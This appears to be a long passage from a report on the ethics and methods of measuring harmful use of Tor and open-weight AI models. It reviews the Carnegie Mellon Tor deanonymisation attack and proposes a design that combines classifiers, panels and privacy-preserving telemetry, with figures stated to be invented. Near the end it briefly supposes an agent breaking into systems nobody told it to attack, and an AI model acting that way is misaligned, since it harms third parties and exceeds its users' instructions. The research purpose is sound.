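The second controversy began in early 2014, when researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, ran an attack on the live Tor network that revealed some users' internet addresses. They advertised a talk about the attack, promising case studies that included drug markets and visitors to child abuse sites, but the university's lawyers withdrew the talk. The researchers had not warned the Tor Project, which found the relays used in the attack and removed them in July.

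*Who's hacking whom?* (Ridgway, 2017) reports that the FBI obtained addresses from the institute's data by subpoena. One of them led to Brian Farrell, who pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs through Silk Road 2 and was sentenced to eight years. It remains unclear whether the FBI was involved in the research before the subpoena.

Farrell's conviction is a real benefit, and people who think Tor shelters criminals may not object to how it was obtained. But the attack also exposed people who weren't suspected of anything. *Why the Tor attack matters*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, says the attack may have identified thousands of people over five months. The post acknowledges that the researchers may have taken strict precautions to protect bystanders, but the university never described any.

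The judge in Farrell's case ruled that Tor users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses, because they disclose those addresses to their internet providers. On that view, American users can expect little protection under the constitutional rule against unreasonable searches once a researcher has recorded their addresses. Hall had warned in 2011 that governments could subpoena research data, and recommended deleting it as soon as possible, though it is safer still not to record it.

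### The Tor Research Safety Board

After the subpoena became public, the Tor Project drafted rules for researchers in *Ethical Tor Research*. One forbade them to harvest onion addresses from a directory relay and then publish or connect to them. A year earlier, Owen and Savage had crawled the sites whose addresses their relays had collected. A reader asked why harvesting addresses from a relay was worse than finding them with a crawler. Another answered that directory relays also reveal addresses whose owners meant to keep them private.

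The Tor Research Safety Board, a group of researchers who study Tor, replaced the draft with nine shorter guidelines:

1. Use a test network whenever possible.
2. Attack only yourself or your own traffic.
3. Collect only data that would be safe to publish.
4. Collect no more than you need.
5. Take reasonable security precautions.
6. Make the data less detailed, for example by grouping values or adding noise.
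7. Make sure the benefits outweigh the risks.
8. Consider what somebody could learn by combining the data with other data.
9. Consider whether users meant the data to be private.

Researchers send the board a description of what they hope to learn, exactly what they plan to do, what the risks are, and why the work is worthwhile despite them. In 2016 three members reviewed a proposal from undergraduates at the University of Maryland, and Syverson (2016) combined their comments into one reply. The board, which now includes McCoy, only gives advice and does not replace a university's ethics committee.

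Researchers have a practical reason to consult the Tor Research Safety Board. Since the Carnegie Mellon attack, the operators of Tor's directory authorities, the servers that list the network's relays, have removed suspicious relays more readily. These operators are likely to leave a study's relays alone if they know about the study and understand it. Jansen and colleagues asked the board for advice before they measured the popularity of an onion site, and the board published their request (Tor Research Safety Board, 2017). Sanatinia and colleagues also had the board review their method before they started their relays.

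The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, sets out broader principles for research on computers and networks. It took three of them from the Belmont Report, the basis of American rules on medical and behavioural research, and added a fourth on law and the public interest. Mani and colleagues submitted their 2018 study of Tor to the safety board and published its feedback. Their design meets the four principles to varying degrees:

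| Menlo principle | What it requires | The 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Seek informed consent, and protect people who cannot give it | Nobody could ask Tor users without identifying them, so the researchers limited what they could learn about any one user |
| Beneficence | Reduce possible harms and weigh them against the benefits | Encryption and added noise hid individual activity in the totals |
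| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | The people observed were Tor users, who could benefit from a better understanding of Tor, but the heaviest users had the least protection |
| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law and be open about methods and results | The researchers published their code, privacy limits and measurements |

The study also followed the board's third, fourth and sixth guidelines closely. The first could not apply, because a test network has no real users to count. The review was less independent than a university committee's would be, since three of the study's five authors are listed as board members. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and publishing the feedback at least lets outsiders judge it.

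In its 2015 draft, the Tor Project warned that researchers are probably doing something dubious if people would object to the study on learning about it. This test works badly for studies of harm, because people who visit abuse sites would object to almost any count of such visits, however well it protected them. The test makes sense only if it refers to the objections of users with nothing criminal to hide.

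### The charge of ignoring victims

The board's guidelines cover risks to Tor users but do not mention the people whom some users harm. Brian Levine, the computer scientist who with Lynn had called for an end to onion services, made a similar complaint about the whole field in a 2022 report to the US Congress. Nurmi and colleagues quote his claim that computer scientists' "ethical failure" to acknowledge harm to children through Tor and Freenet, a similar network, is "vast". He wrote that the leading security and privacy conferences had published dozens of papers on such networks in a decade, virtually none of which mentioned these harms.

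Nurmi and colleagues add that the conferences already require authors to discuss harms but do not strictly enforce this. They cite a study of why people use Tor, which never mentioned child abuse although one interviewee had brought it up.

The charge is strongest against studies of what people do on Tor. A paper on making relays faster has less reason to discuss abuse, but if it justifies the work by its value to dissidents, it should also acknowledge that abusers will get a faster network. The 2018 study falls between these. It aimed to understand how people use and misuse Tor, yet its published counts of ordinary websites group them by popularity and country, not by harm. The same tools could also have counted requests for sites on a list of known abuse sites, though only if there were many such requests.

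*Increasing the Efficacy of Investigations of Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (Levine, 2022) reports that many victims live with depression and anxiety as adults, and that some fear a stranger will recognise them, or even their children, from old images. Levine argues that investigators must keep discovering new places where abuse happens, especially for the sake of victims too young or too frightened to report it. If researchers could find such places but decide not to look, some preventable abuse may continue.

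A reader of the Tor Project's 2015 draft made a different argument for measurement. The reader asked how anyone could disprove the claim that Tor is only for crime while refusing to find out what people use it for. A lack of data can therefore also hurt the users whom the rules protect.

One reply is that a percentage helps nobody unless someone acts on it, and police who want to identify a suspect can ask a court for a warrant. Another is that careless measurement also harms people, such as a dissident whose address ends up in a seized file, and they may never learn what exposed them. Nick, who wrote up the 2011 panel, pointed out that Tor users are easy targets because they would have to give up even more privacy to seek redress.

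These replies justify refusing to collect dangerous data, but not refusing to measure. Nurmi and colleagues counted abuse sites and searches without identifying visitors, and used what they learned to filter search results and direct people to help. Researchers should have a reason for not using a safe method when one exists. No safe method is known for some questions, including how many people visit abuse sites, and it may well be right to leave those unanswered. But researchers should then acknowledge that victims may be among those harmed by the lack of answers.

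### Material that researchers may not view

Crawlers that count abuse sites save only text because downloading CSAM is a crime in many countries, even for research. Nurmi and colleagues found that the text often includes image names and captions, and that even sites requiring a login or payment usually describe samples on their front page.

The researchers acknowledge that opening a random sample of 1,000 sites would be the most accurate check, but they ruled this out for ethical, legal and safety reasons. Their error rates therefore show how well the software agrees with people who read the same text. Neither the software nor the readers could detect a site that advertised images it did not have, and a larger sample would not help. Only an organisation that may lawfully view the images, such as the IWF, could find out how often this happens.

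The team released the questionnaire responses but withheld the website text, which could lead readers to abuse material, and the search logs, which might reveal who had searched. Other researchers therefore can't fully check the share of sites or searches. Respondents to the questionnaire had given informed consent, but the people behind the 110 million search sessions had not been asked. The board that approved the questionnaire belonged to Protect Children, the charity that ran it.

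### Servers left open by mistake

Studies of exposed model servers raise the 2008 argument again, because anyone on the internet can read what these servers reveal. A commenter on Shostack + Friends Blog answered a similar argument about carelessly shared files with the example of a woman who undresses with her blinds open. A fence hides her from the neighbours, and it has never occurred to her that somebody on a distant hill might have a telescope. Many owners of exposed servers are in her position, because a common way of installing Ollama opens it to the internet without their noticing.

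Reading users' messages needs a stronger justification than reading system prompts. SentinelLABS and Censys read system prompts, which operators write and which often reveal little about any individual. UpGuard read what people were typing into exposed chatbots, and those people had not set up the server and could not have known that it was open. UpGuard had a justification, because it found role-play about children that a list of installed models would not have revealed, but it could not have known this before it looked.

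Sending prompts to a stranger's server goes further than reading data, because it makes the owner's machine do work. Censys did this when it questioned models on exposed servers in 2025, and its article doesn't mention any attempt to tell the owners or any ethics review. The questions were harmless and probably took very little computation on each server. But the operator of a decoy server would have recorded them as uninvited questions about the model, which some security companies treat as an attack.

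The IETF's *Safe Internet Measurement* (2025), a set of draft guidelines, tells researchers to consider local law before any experiment that could endanger users, and warns that it does not replace an ethics review. In another version, the IRTF notes that any conceivable internet measurement might affect someone's safety. Telling owners that their servers are open would reduce that risk, though researchers can often identify only the hosting company that owns the address. Notifying owners would also shrink the sample for the next study, but that is a poor reason to leave them uninformed.

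A scan of exposed servers passes Soghoian's test if its purpose is to learn about exposed servers, but fails if researchers treat those servers as a sample of all local use. Jean Camp's objection at the 2011 panel also applies to the second case. She called it bad science to study Tor users merely because they were easy to observe.

### Conversations, models and published figures

Companies that host models usually rely on their terms of service for permission to analyse conversations. The users of *WildChat* explicitly agreed to publication. On OpenRouter, the customer who accepts a discount in return for sharing prompts may be an app developer, whose users may never have heard of OpenRouter. Conversations also mention third parties, such as a patient or a former partner, who have not given consent.

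Labelling conversations for harm creates a further risk, because the labels turn a log into a list of suspects. If harmful users are rare, most of the people on that list may be harmless. After the Carnegie Mellon affair, researchers should assume that a court might order them to hand it over. They can avoid this by keeping only the totals.

Models built for abuse pose the same difficulty as abuse sites. Testing whether an image model produces CSAM would mean making some. Even possessing a model designed to make it may become a crime in Britain, where the Crime and Policing Bill that the government introduced in 2025 included that offence. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, even of adults. Researchers can test altered language models more freely, as Sokhansanj did, though some of the answers may be dangerous to publish.

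Published results can also help offenders. If researchers rank models by how rarely they refuse harmful requests, a regulator can use the ranking to decide which models to examine, but a fraudster can also use it to choose one to download. A list of deepfake models would direct readers to sexual images of the women they depict. Researchers can often publish totals and give the models' names only to repositories and other researchers, but this makes errors harder for the public to find, as it did with Owen and Savage's addresses.

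A misleading percentage can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Readers who mistake the 80 per cent of onion-site requests for a share of Tor users will suspect four users in five. The true share would be about 2 per cent if abuse visitors made ten times as many requests as other onion-site users and 6.7 per cent of Tor users visited onion services. That estimate combines data from two periods and assumes the factor of ten, but it shows how far a headline could mislead an employer or a police officer. People who run uncensored models for fiction or security work could face similar suspicion if a count of harmful uses includes everything such models do.

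### Who could enforce rules for studies of models

Soghoian's proposal depended on conference committees, which can reject a paper. Those committees have no power over Censys, SentinelLABS, UpGuard or GreyNoise, which publish their findings on their own websites. The Tor Research Safety Board benefits from the directory authorities' power to remove relays, but nobody can exclude a scanner from the whole internet. Repositories and hosting companies could set conditions for access to their records, though they also have a stake in what researchers find.

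University researchers still answer to ethics committees, but a committee may not consider a study of servers to be research on people. Hall warned in 2011 that committees would not understand the risks of studying tools like Tor. A committee today could treat a saved system prompt as a software setting, much as the University of Colorado treated Tor traffic in 2008, and decide that the study needs no review.

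## What a sound measurement of open-weight model use could look like

No government, company or research group appears to have measured what share of all open-weight model use is harmful, or published a full plan for doing so. Several official bodies have asked for better evidence, and engineers have built systems that could supply part of it. Combining host logs, panels, software reports and court records would give a range instead of a single figure. Most of the uncertainty would probably come from use on personal machines.

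### What others have proposed

The broadest official proposal is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, published in July 2024. It recommends that the US government keep collecting and evaluating evidence of the risks and benefits of open-weight models, and act if necessary. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each and list possible responses in advance. One suggested indicator is how widely people have adopted a system.

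The example in the appendix, however, is about how much education someone would need to build a weapon with a model's help, and where they could get the materials. The answers to these questions would not depend on how many people had tried.

Other official reports also do not count uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a different gap, in the evidence on how well safeguards against misuse of open-weight models work in practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes openness about deployment as a prerequisite for finding out where AI causes harm. It cites an index in which developers scored only 15 per cent on average for disclosing their models' downstream impact, their lowest score in any area. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025) calls for risk assessments that can adapt to changing patterns of use, which would first require someone to observe those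 patterns.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) states the problem most directly, though only for sexual abuse images. It describes a regulator who wants to know how widely people use a particular open-weight model to make such images, and treats this as an unsolved research problem. The regulator could look at downloads, modified versions and the example images that uploaders post. But uploaders can falsify much of this information, and it disappears when a model moves to a private forum.

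Tse and colleagues describe monitoring after release as "methodologically underdeveloped". They suggest that developers watch for abuse of similar closed models, examine modified versions in public repositories and share warnings with each other. These methods could reveal a new kind of misuse but not how common it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tools that trace harmful models back to their origin. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such tools in the technical reports of popular open-weight models.

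*The ATOM Report* (2026) measures adoption of open language models using downloads, the number of models built on each one, and tokens processed through OpenRouter. These measures would help estimate total use, but calculating the harmful share would also require an estimate of harmful use.

### Fixing the quantity in advance

The design described from here on is a new construction, not a proposal by any of these bodies. It combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately, and its figures are invented. It has five steps:

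1. Write down the unit, the period and the definition of harm.
2. Divide use according to who runs the model, and estimate how much use falls into each part.
3. Have outsiders review the plan before anyone collects data.
4. Measure the harmful share of each part with the method that suits it.
5. Combine the results, and publish them with their error rates and bounds.

The unit of measurement would be a session, meaning all the requests one person sends without a gap of more than 30 minutes. When an app serves thousands of people through one account, its developer would have to pass an anonymous session number to the host. Every part of the measurement would cover the same calendar month, because open-weight use can double in a month.

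A session is harmful if the model gave real help with something on a published list, such as making CSAM, making sexual images of real people without their consent, fraud, or breaking into computers. Refused requests go into a separate count. Reviewers can mark a session "harmful", "harmless" or "unclear". Counting the unclear sessions as harmless gives a lower figure, and counting them as harmful gives an upper one. The results should also show each kind of harm separately, since a single total would give a spam email the same weight as an abuse image.

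The next step is to divide use into four parts:

| Who runs the model | Main method | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies | A shared classifier, with only combined totals leaving the hosts | Hosts that refuse to take part |
| Organisations, on their own servers | Checks of random sessions at organisations that agree | Organisations that refuse |
| Individuals, on personal machines | A paid panel and opt-in reports from software | People who decline |
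| Services built for abuse | Test purchases and court records | Services that nobody has found |

A service built for abuse belongs in the last row only if it runs its own copy of a model. If it rents one from a host, the host's logs already include its sessions, so adding them to the last row would count them twice.

Researchers also have to decide which services count as "built for abuse", and existing laws define this differently. According to Mai and colleagues, the law in England and Wales covers image generators made with the intention of producing CSAM. A Minnesota law covers services that let users create fake nude images of an identifiable person, whatever the service's purpose. The Minnesota approach is easier to apply, because researchers can observe what a service does more easily than what its owner intended.

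The amount of use in each part is hard to estimate. Hosts can count their own sessions, but the other parts need surveys. Scans of exposed servers are a poor substitute. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the servers it found, and servers on home and telecoms networks ran a model less of the time than those at small cloud companies. A count of servers would therefore overstate home use. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so surveys should also cover model size.

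An outside board should review the plan before data collection starts, much as the Tor Research Safety Board does for studies of Tor. The board should include representatives of both victims and users. Publishing the plan at that stage would also stop the researchers or their funders from later choosing the unit that gives the most convenient result.

### Hosting companies and organisations' own servers

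Every host would run the same version of one classifier on a random sample of its sessions. Reviewers at the host would then check some of the flagged sessions and some of the others, as Nurmi and colleagues did with onion sites. Suppose the sample contains a million sessions:

| | Sessions | Checked by hand | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 4,000 |
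| Not flagged | 980,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 980 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 205 | 4,980 |

About 0.5 per cent of the sessions are harmful, although the classifier flagged 2 per cent. The estimate in the second row is the least reliable, because it comes from multiplying five cases by 196. Chance could easily have produced as few as two such cases or as many as eleven, so the number of missed sessions could be from about 300 to 2,300. If reviewers mark another 0.5 per cent of sessions as unclear, the harmful share of hosted sessions is between 0.5 and 1 per cent.

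The hosts could combine their totals with a tool like PrivCount, so that nobody learns any single host's figure. A company is more likely to join if the result can't lead to news stories about its own customers. Counting people instead of sessions would require Fenske and colleagues' protocol for counting distinct items across many contributors. The hosts would apply it to something their customers reuse, such as an email address, so that a fraudster with accounts at three hosts counts once. The protocol can handle tens of thousands of items within hours, which may be enough for harmful accounts, but the hosts have far more customers than that in total.

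Hosts that promise not to keep prompts could classify each session as it happens and store only the count. Reviewers would then have no text to check, unless some customers agreed to share theirs.

To measure use on organisations' own servers, researchers could choose organisations at random and ask them to have a few hundred sessions checked on their premises. A hospital could have its own staff do this, so that no patient's details leave the building. If the checkers find no harmful sessions among *n* chosen at random, the 95 per cent interval for the harmful share runs from zero to roughly 3/*n*, or 0.5 per cent for 600 sessions. The result covers only organisations that agree to take part, and one that suspects its staff of misusing a model may well refuse.

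### Services built for abuse

Researchers could test a fraud service by paying for a month of access, asking it for a phishing letter addressed to themselves, and looking for signs of which model wrote it. They would learn whether the service works, but not how many customers it has or what they ask for.

Testing what image services will produce may itself be illegal. Mai and colleagues report that a 2026 law for England and Wales lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM or non-consensual sexual images of adults, but the scheme is not yet in operation. The United States has no such exemption. For now, researchers can examine these services only from the outside, for example by measuring visits to their websites. Mai and colleagues cite a report that sites for making fake nudes of real people receive over 40 million unique visitors a month. Many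 visitors may leave without making an image, and some of the sites may not use open-weight models.

Court records are better evidence, particularly when police have seized a service's database. It would show customers and payments, as the Hansa database did for a drug market, and perhaps prompts. A seized personal computer can also help. If a model leaves a watermark (a hidden signal) in its images, investigators may be able to tell whether the computer's owner created an image or only downloaded it. But police choose which services to pursue, and they probably catch the careless ones first.

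Some customers of these services will be researchers, journalists or police, and others will never use what they bought. A range of 80 to 100 per cent for the harmful share allows for both groups.

### Panels of people who run models at home

For personal machines, the most informative method is probably a paid panel whose members agree to let software label their sessions. Recruiting them is expensive. If one adult in fifty runs a model at home, researchers must contact 50,000 adults to find 1,000 who do, and many of those will decline. Recruiting on a forum would be much cheaper. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for running and adapting open models. But its members probably know more about models, and use them more, than someone who installed Ollama once.

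People who know that software is labelling their sessions may also behave better or use a second computer. A questionnaire with randomised response would hide their individual answers, though that method has had disappointing results in online surveys.

### Reports with noise added on the device

Programs such as Ollama could instead ask all their users to report anonymously. Vinjam and Narukulla (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, include something similar in a proposed standard for local AI. The device would add noise to its reports about the topics of people's queries before sending them. Their aim is to help the companies that supply the technology, not to measure harm, and Vinjam has applied for patents on parts of the design. A version for measuring harm could work as follows:

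1. The program asks once whether the user wants to take part, and reports nothing unless they agree.
2. At the end of the month it picks one session at random, and a small classifier on the device labels it harmful or harmless.
3. The program keeps that label with a probability of 73 per cent and reverses it with a probability of 27 per cent.
4. It sends only the resulting "yes" or "no", by a route that hides the user's internet address.
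5. The researchers subtract the number of "yes" reports that reversed labels would produce.

*An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme* (2025) combines noise added on the device with Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that could handle the fourth step. Oblivious HTTP sends each report through an intermediary that can't read it. The intermediary removes the sender's address before forwarding the report to the recipient, who can read it.

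The probabilities in the third step correspond to a privacy parameter ε of 1. In general, the device keeps the true label with this probability:

*q* = *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε)

If one session in a thousand is harmful, a "yes" raises the probability that a particular user's session was harmful from 0.1 to only 0.27 per cent, which is far too low to justify accusing anyone.

That protection makes rare harm almost impossible to measure. If *y* is the share of "yes" reports from *n* users, the estimated harmful share *s* and its standard error are:

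*s* = (*y* + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1)

standard error = √(*y*(1 − *y*) / *n*) / (2*q* − 1)

With a million users and no harmful sessions, reversed labels would produce about 268,940 "yes" reports. If 1,000 of the users had a harmful session picked, the expected count would rise by only 462, while the actual count typically varies by about 443 in either direction by chance. The standard error of the estimated harmful share is about 0.1 percentage points, so a share of 0.1 per cent would have a 95 per cent interval from below zero to 0.29 per cent. A share of 1 per cent would be measurable, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

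More frequent reports would reduce the error but weaken the privacy protection. In the worst case, the privacy parameters of separate reports add up, so a device that reported every day for a month would have a total of 30 instead of 1. Picking one session per device also gives every user equal weight, even if some run a hundred times as many sessions as others. To correct for this, each device would also have to report roughly how many sessions it ran, with more noise added.

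### Adding the noise later

Researchers could get far more precise results by adding the noise once, to the total, but then something other than the user's device has to handle the true labels. Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017, divides each label between servers run by independent organisations. As with PrivCount's random numbers, each piece is meaningless on its own, and only the servers' combined totals reveal the count. The servers can also check, without seeing a label, that it is a 0 or a 1, so nobody can submit a single label that counts as 500 harmful sessions.

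*PREAMBLE* (2025), a paper on private aggregation, cites Mozilla's 2018 test of using Prio to collect browser statistics. A group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, has been drafting a common protocol for systems that divide data as Prio does.

Google already uses another approach to study how people use generative AI. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which devices upload encrypted text to sealed hardware, whose operator can't look inside. A language model in the hardware sorts each upload, and the system releases only totals with added noise. Before sending anything, each device checks that a public log lists the software that will process its data.

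This system could label local sessions more accurately than a small classifier on the user's device. But the prompts would leave the device, and many people run local models to avoid that. Users would also have to trust the chip's maker. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the encrypted data or its processing time might still reveal something. Their system also protects each upload separately, so people who upload frequently get weaker protection.

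If noise were added to the total, the amount needed to hide one person among a million would typically change the count by only one or two. At a harmful share of 0.1 per cent, the standard error would fall from about 0.1 to 0.003 percentage points, and nearly all of the remaining error would come from sampling.

A panel offers similar gains. If 1 per cent of sessions are harmful, 10,000 randomly chosen people who share true labels give about the same precision as a million people whose devices add noise to their reports. Researchers can also study how panel members differ from people who declined to join. Noisy reports from software are therefore worth collecting only if they cost very little or reach people who would never join a panel.

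### Combining the parts

Suppose the four measurements give these results. The contributions are in percentage points of all use:

| Who runs the model | Share of all use | Harmful share | Contribution to the total | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies | 50% | 0.5–1% | 0.25–0.50 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 35% | 0–0.5% | 0–0.18 | 0.18 |
| Individuals | 14% | 1–10% | 0.14–1.40 | 1.26 |
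| Services built for abuse | 1% | 80–100% | 0.80–1.00 | 0.20 |
| All | 100% | | 1.2–3.1 | 1.9 |

Between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent of all sessions are harmful. Individuals account for only 14 per cent of use, but uncertainty about their use accounts for two-thirds of the width of that range. Halving that uncertainty would narrow the range by 0.63 points, while halving the uncertainty about hosted use would narrow it by 0.13. Hosted use makes up half of all use and is the easiest to study, so researchers risk spending most of their money on it even though this would narrow the range least.

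Services built for abuse account for one session in a hundred but contribute two-thirds of the lower limit, so the result is very sensitive to their share of use. If that share were 2 per cent instead of 1, and hosting companies' share were 49 per cent, the total would be 2.0 to 4.1 per cent.

The range also depends on an assumption about people who didn't take part. Suppose a tenth of use on personal machines comes from participants, and 1 per cent of their sessions are harmful. The table's range of 1 to 10 per cent for personal machines then assumes that the harmful share among everybody else is between 1 and 11 per cent. Without that assumption, their share could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, which would put the share for all personal machines between 0.1 and 90.1 per cent, and the total between 1.1 and 14.3 per cent.

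Researchers should publish both ranges so that readers who disagree with the 11 per cent figure can substitute their own and recalculate the total.

### Harmful users who stay out

The most serious objection is that people who do harm will not join a panel or switch on reporting. Better privacy technology may persuade a few of them, but most have nothing to gain by taking part.

Staged releases offer a partial check. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model first to security partners and then to users of the hosted version, before publishing the weights. While a model is available only through its developer, the developer can see all of its use. Suppose a developer sees a million sessions in the month before it publishes the weights, of which 10,000 are harmful. In the month after, it sees 800,000, of which 5,000 are harmful. If nothing else changed, 5,000 of the 200,000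 sessions that moved elsewhere were harmful, or 2.5 per cent, compared with about 0.6 per cent of those that stayed. That would be evidence that harmful users are more likely than others to leave when they can.

Some of them may have moved to another host instead of running the model at home, or switched to a different model. The comparison also leaves out people who waited for the weights and never used the hosted version, who may well include the most careful offenders. But it would be better than guessing about non-participants, and it needs only records the developer already has.

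### Software that people can change

Anyone can publish a copy of an open-source program with the reporting removed. This doesn't change the result if the people who use the copy would have declined to report anyway, but if the copy is popular, the researchers also lose users who would have agreed.

Fake reports could do more damage. If 10,000 fake devices joined a million real ones and always sent "yes", they would raise the estimate by about 1.6 percentage points, despite making up only 1 per cent of the devices, because the correction for reversed labels magnifies their effect. If they always sent "no", they would lower the estimate by about 0.6 points. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system also doesn't prevent fake uploads. A panel is much safer from fake reports because the researchers choose its members.

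### Hosts that would prefer a low number

A host could leave harmful sessions out of its count, and no encryption can detect this. Fenske and colleagues' protocol can identify a participant who sabotages the final calculation, but not a host that deleted sessions before it started counting.

Auditors could make it risky for a host to omit harmful sessions from its records. They would open ordinary accounts and run 50 sessions that the classifier should flag, such as requests for phishing letters. The host would have to commit to a list of all its session numbers before learning which sessions the auditors had planted. If it had dropped a tenth of its harmful sessions at random, the chance that all 50 would still be on the list would be about 0.5 per cent. In many countries auditors could not legally plant CSAM requests, so a host could still hide those.

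Hosts that refused to take part would be a bigger problem than hosts that cheated moderately. If hosts with a fifth of all hosted sessions stayed out, and researchers assumed nothing about those sessions, the upper limit for all use would rise by about ten percentage points. Hosts have little reason to volunteer, so a government would probably have to require participation or make it a condition of public contracts.

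### Agents and the meaning of one use

A session is a reasonable unit for a conversation but a poor one for an agent, which may work for days without a 30-minute gap. Suppose 999 of 1,000 sessions use 10,000 tokens each, and nine of those sessions are harmful. In the remaining session, an agent uses 5 million tokens to attack 200 companies. One per cent of the sessions are harmful, but they account for 34 per cent of the tokens. If each attack counted as a separate use, 17 per cent of uses would be harmful.

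No single unit of measurement will suit both chatbots and agents, so the plan should name sessions as the main unit, require the share to be calculated by tokens as well, and report agents separately. Reviewers need to label both what an agent did and what its user asked for, because an agent can break into a system that nobody told it to attack.

### The cost in privacy

People often run models locally to keep their prompts private, which NTIA notes can be important in healthcare and finance. A reporting feature could drive these users away even if it is off by default, because they would have to trust that it stays off. A later version or a new law could also turn it into a way of identifying people.

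Opt-in reporting may add too little information to justify that cost. If researchers measured the other three parts and learned nothing about personal machines, the total would lie between 1.1 and 15.7 per cent. Accurate reports from a tenth of personal use would lower the upper limit only to 14.3 per cent, unless researchers also made an assumption about the remaining use.

Compulsory reporting would in theory narrow the range further, but people who do harm would be the first to remove it, and everybody else would lose their privacy. A paid panel collects data only from people who have agreed to take part, and comparing hosted use before and after a release requires no new data. Those two methods should come first. Developers of local software should add reporting only if a panel shows that reporting would reach people the panel could not.
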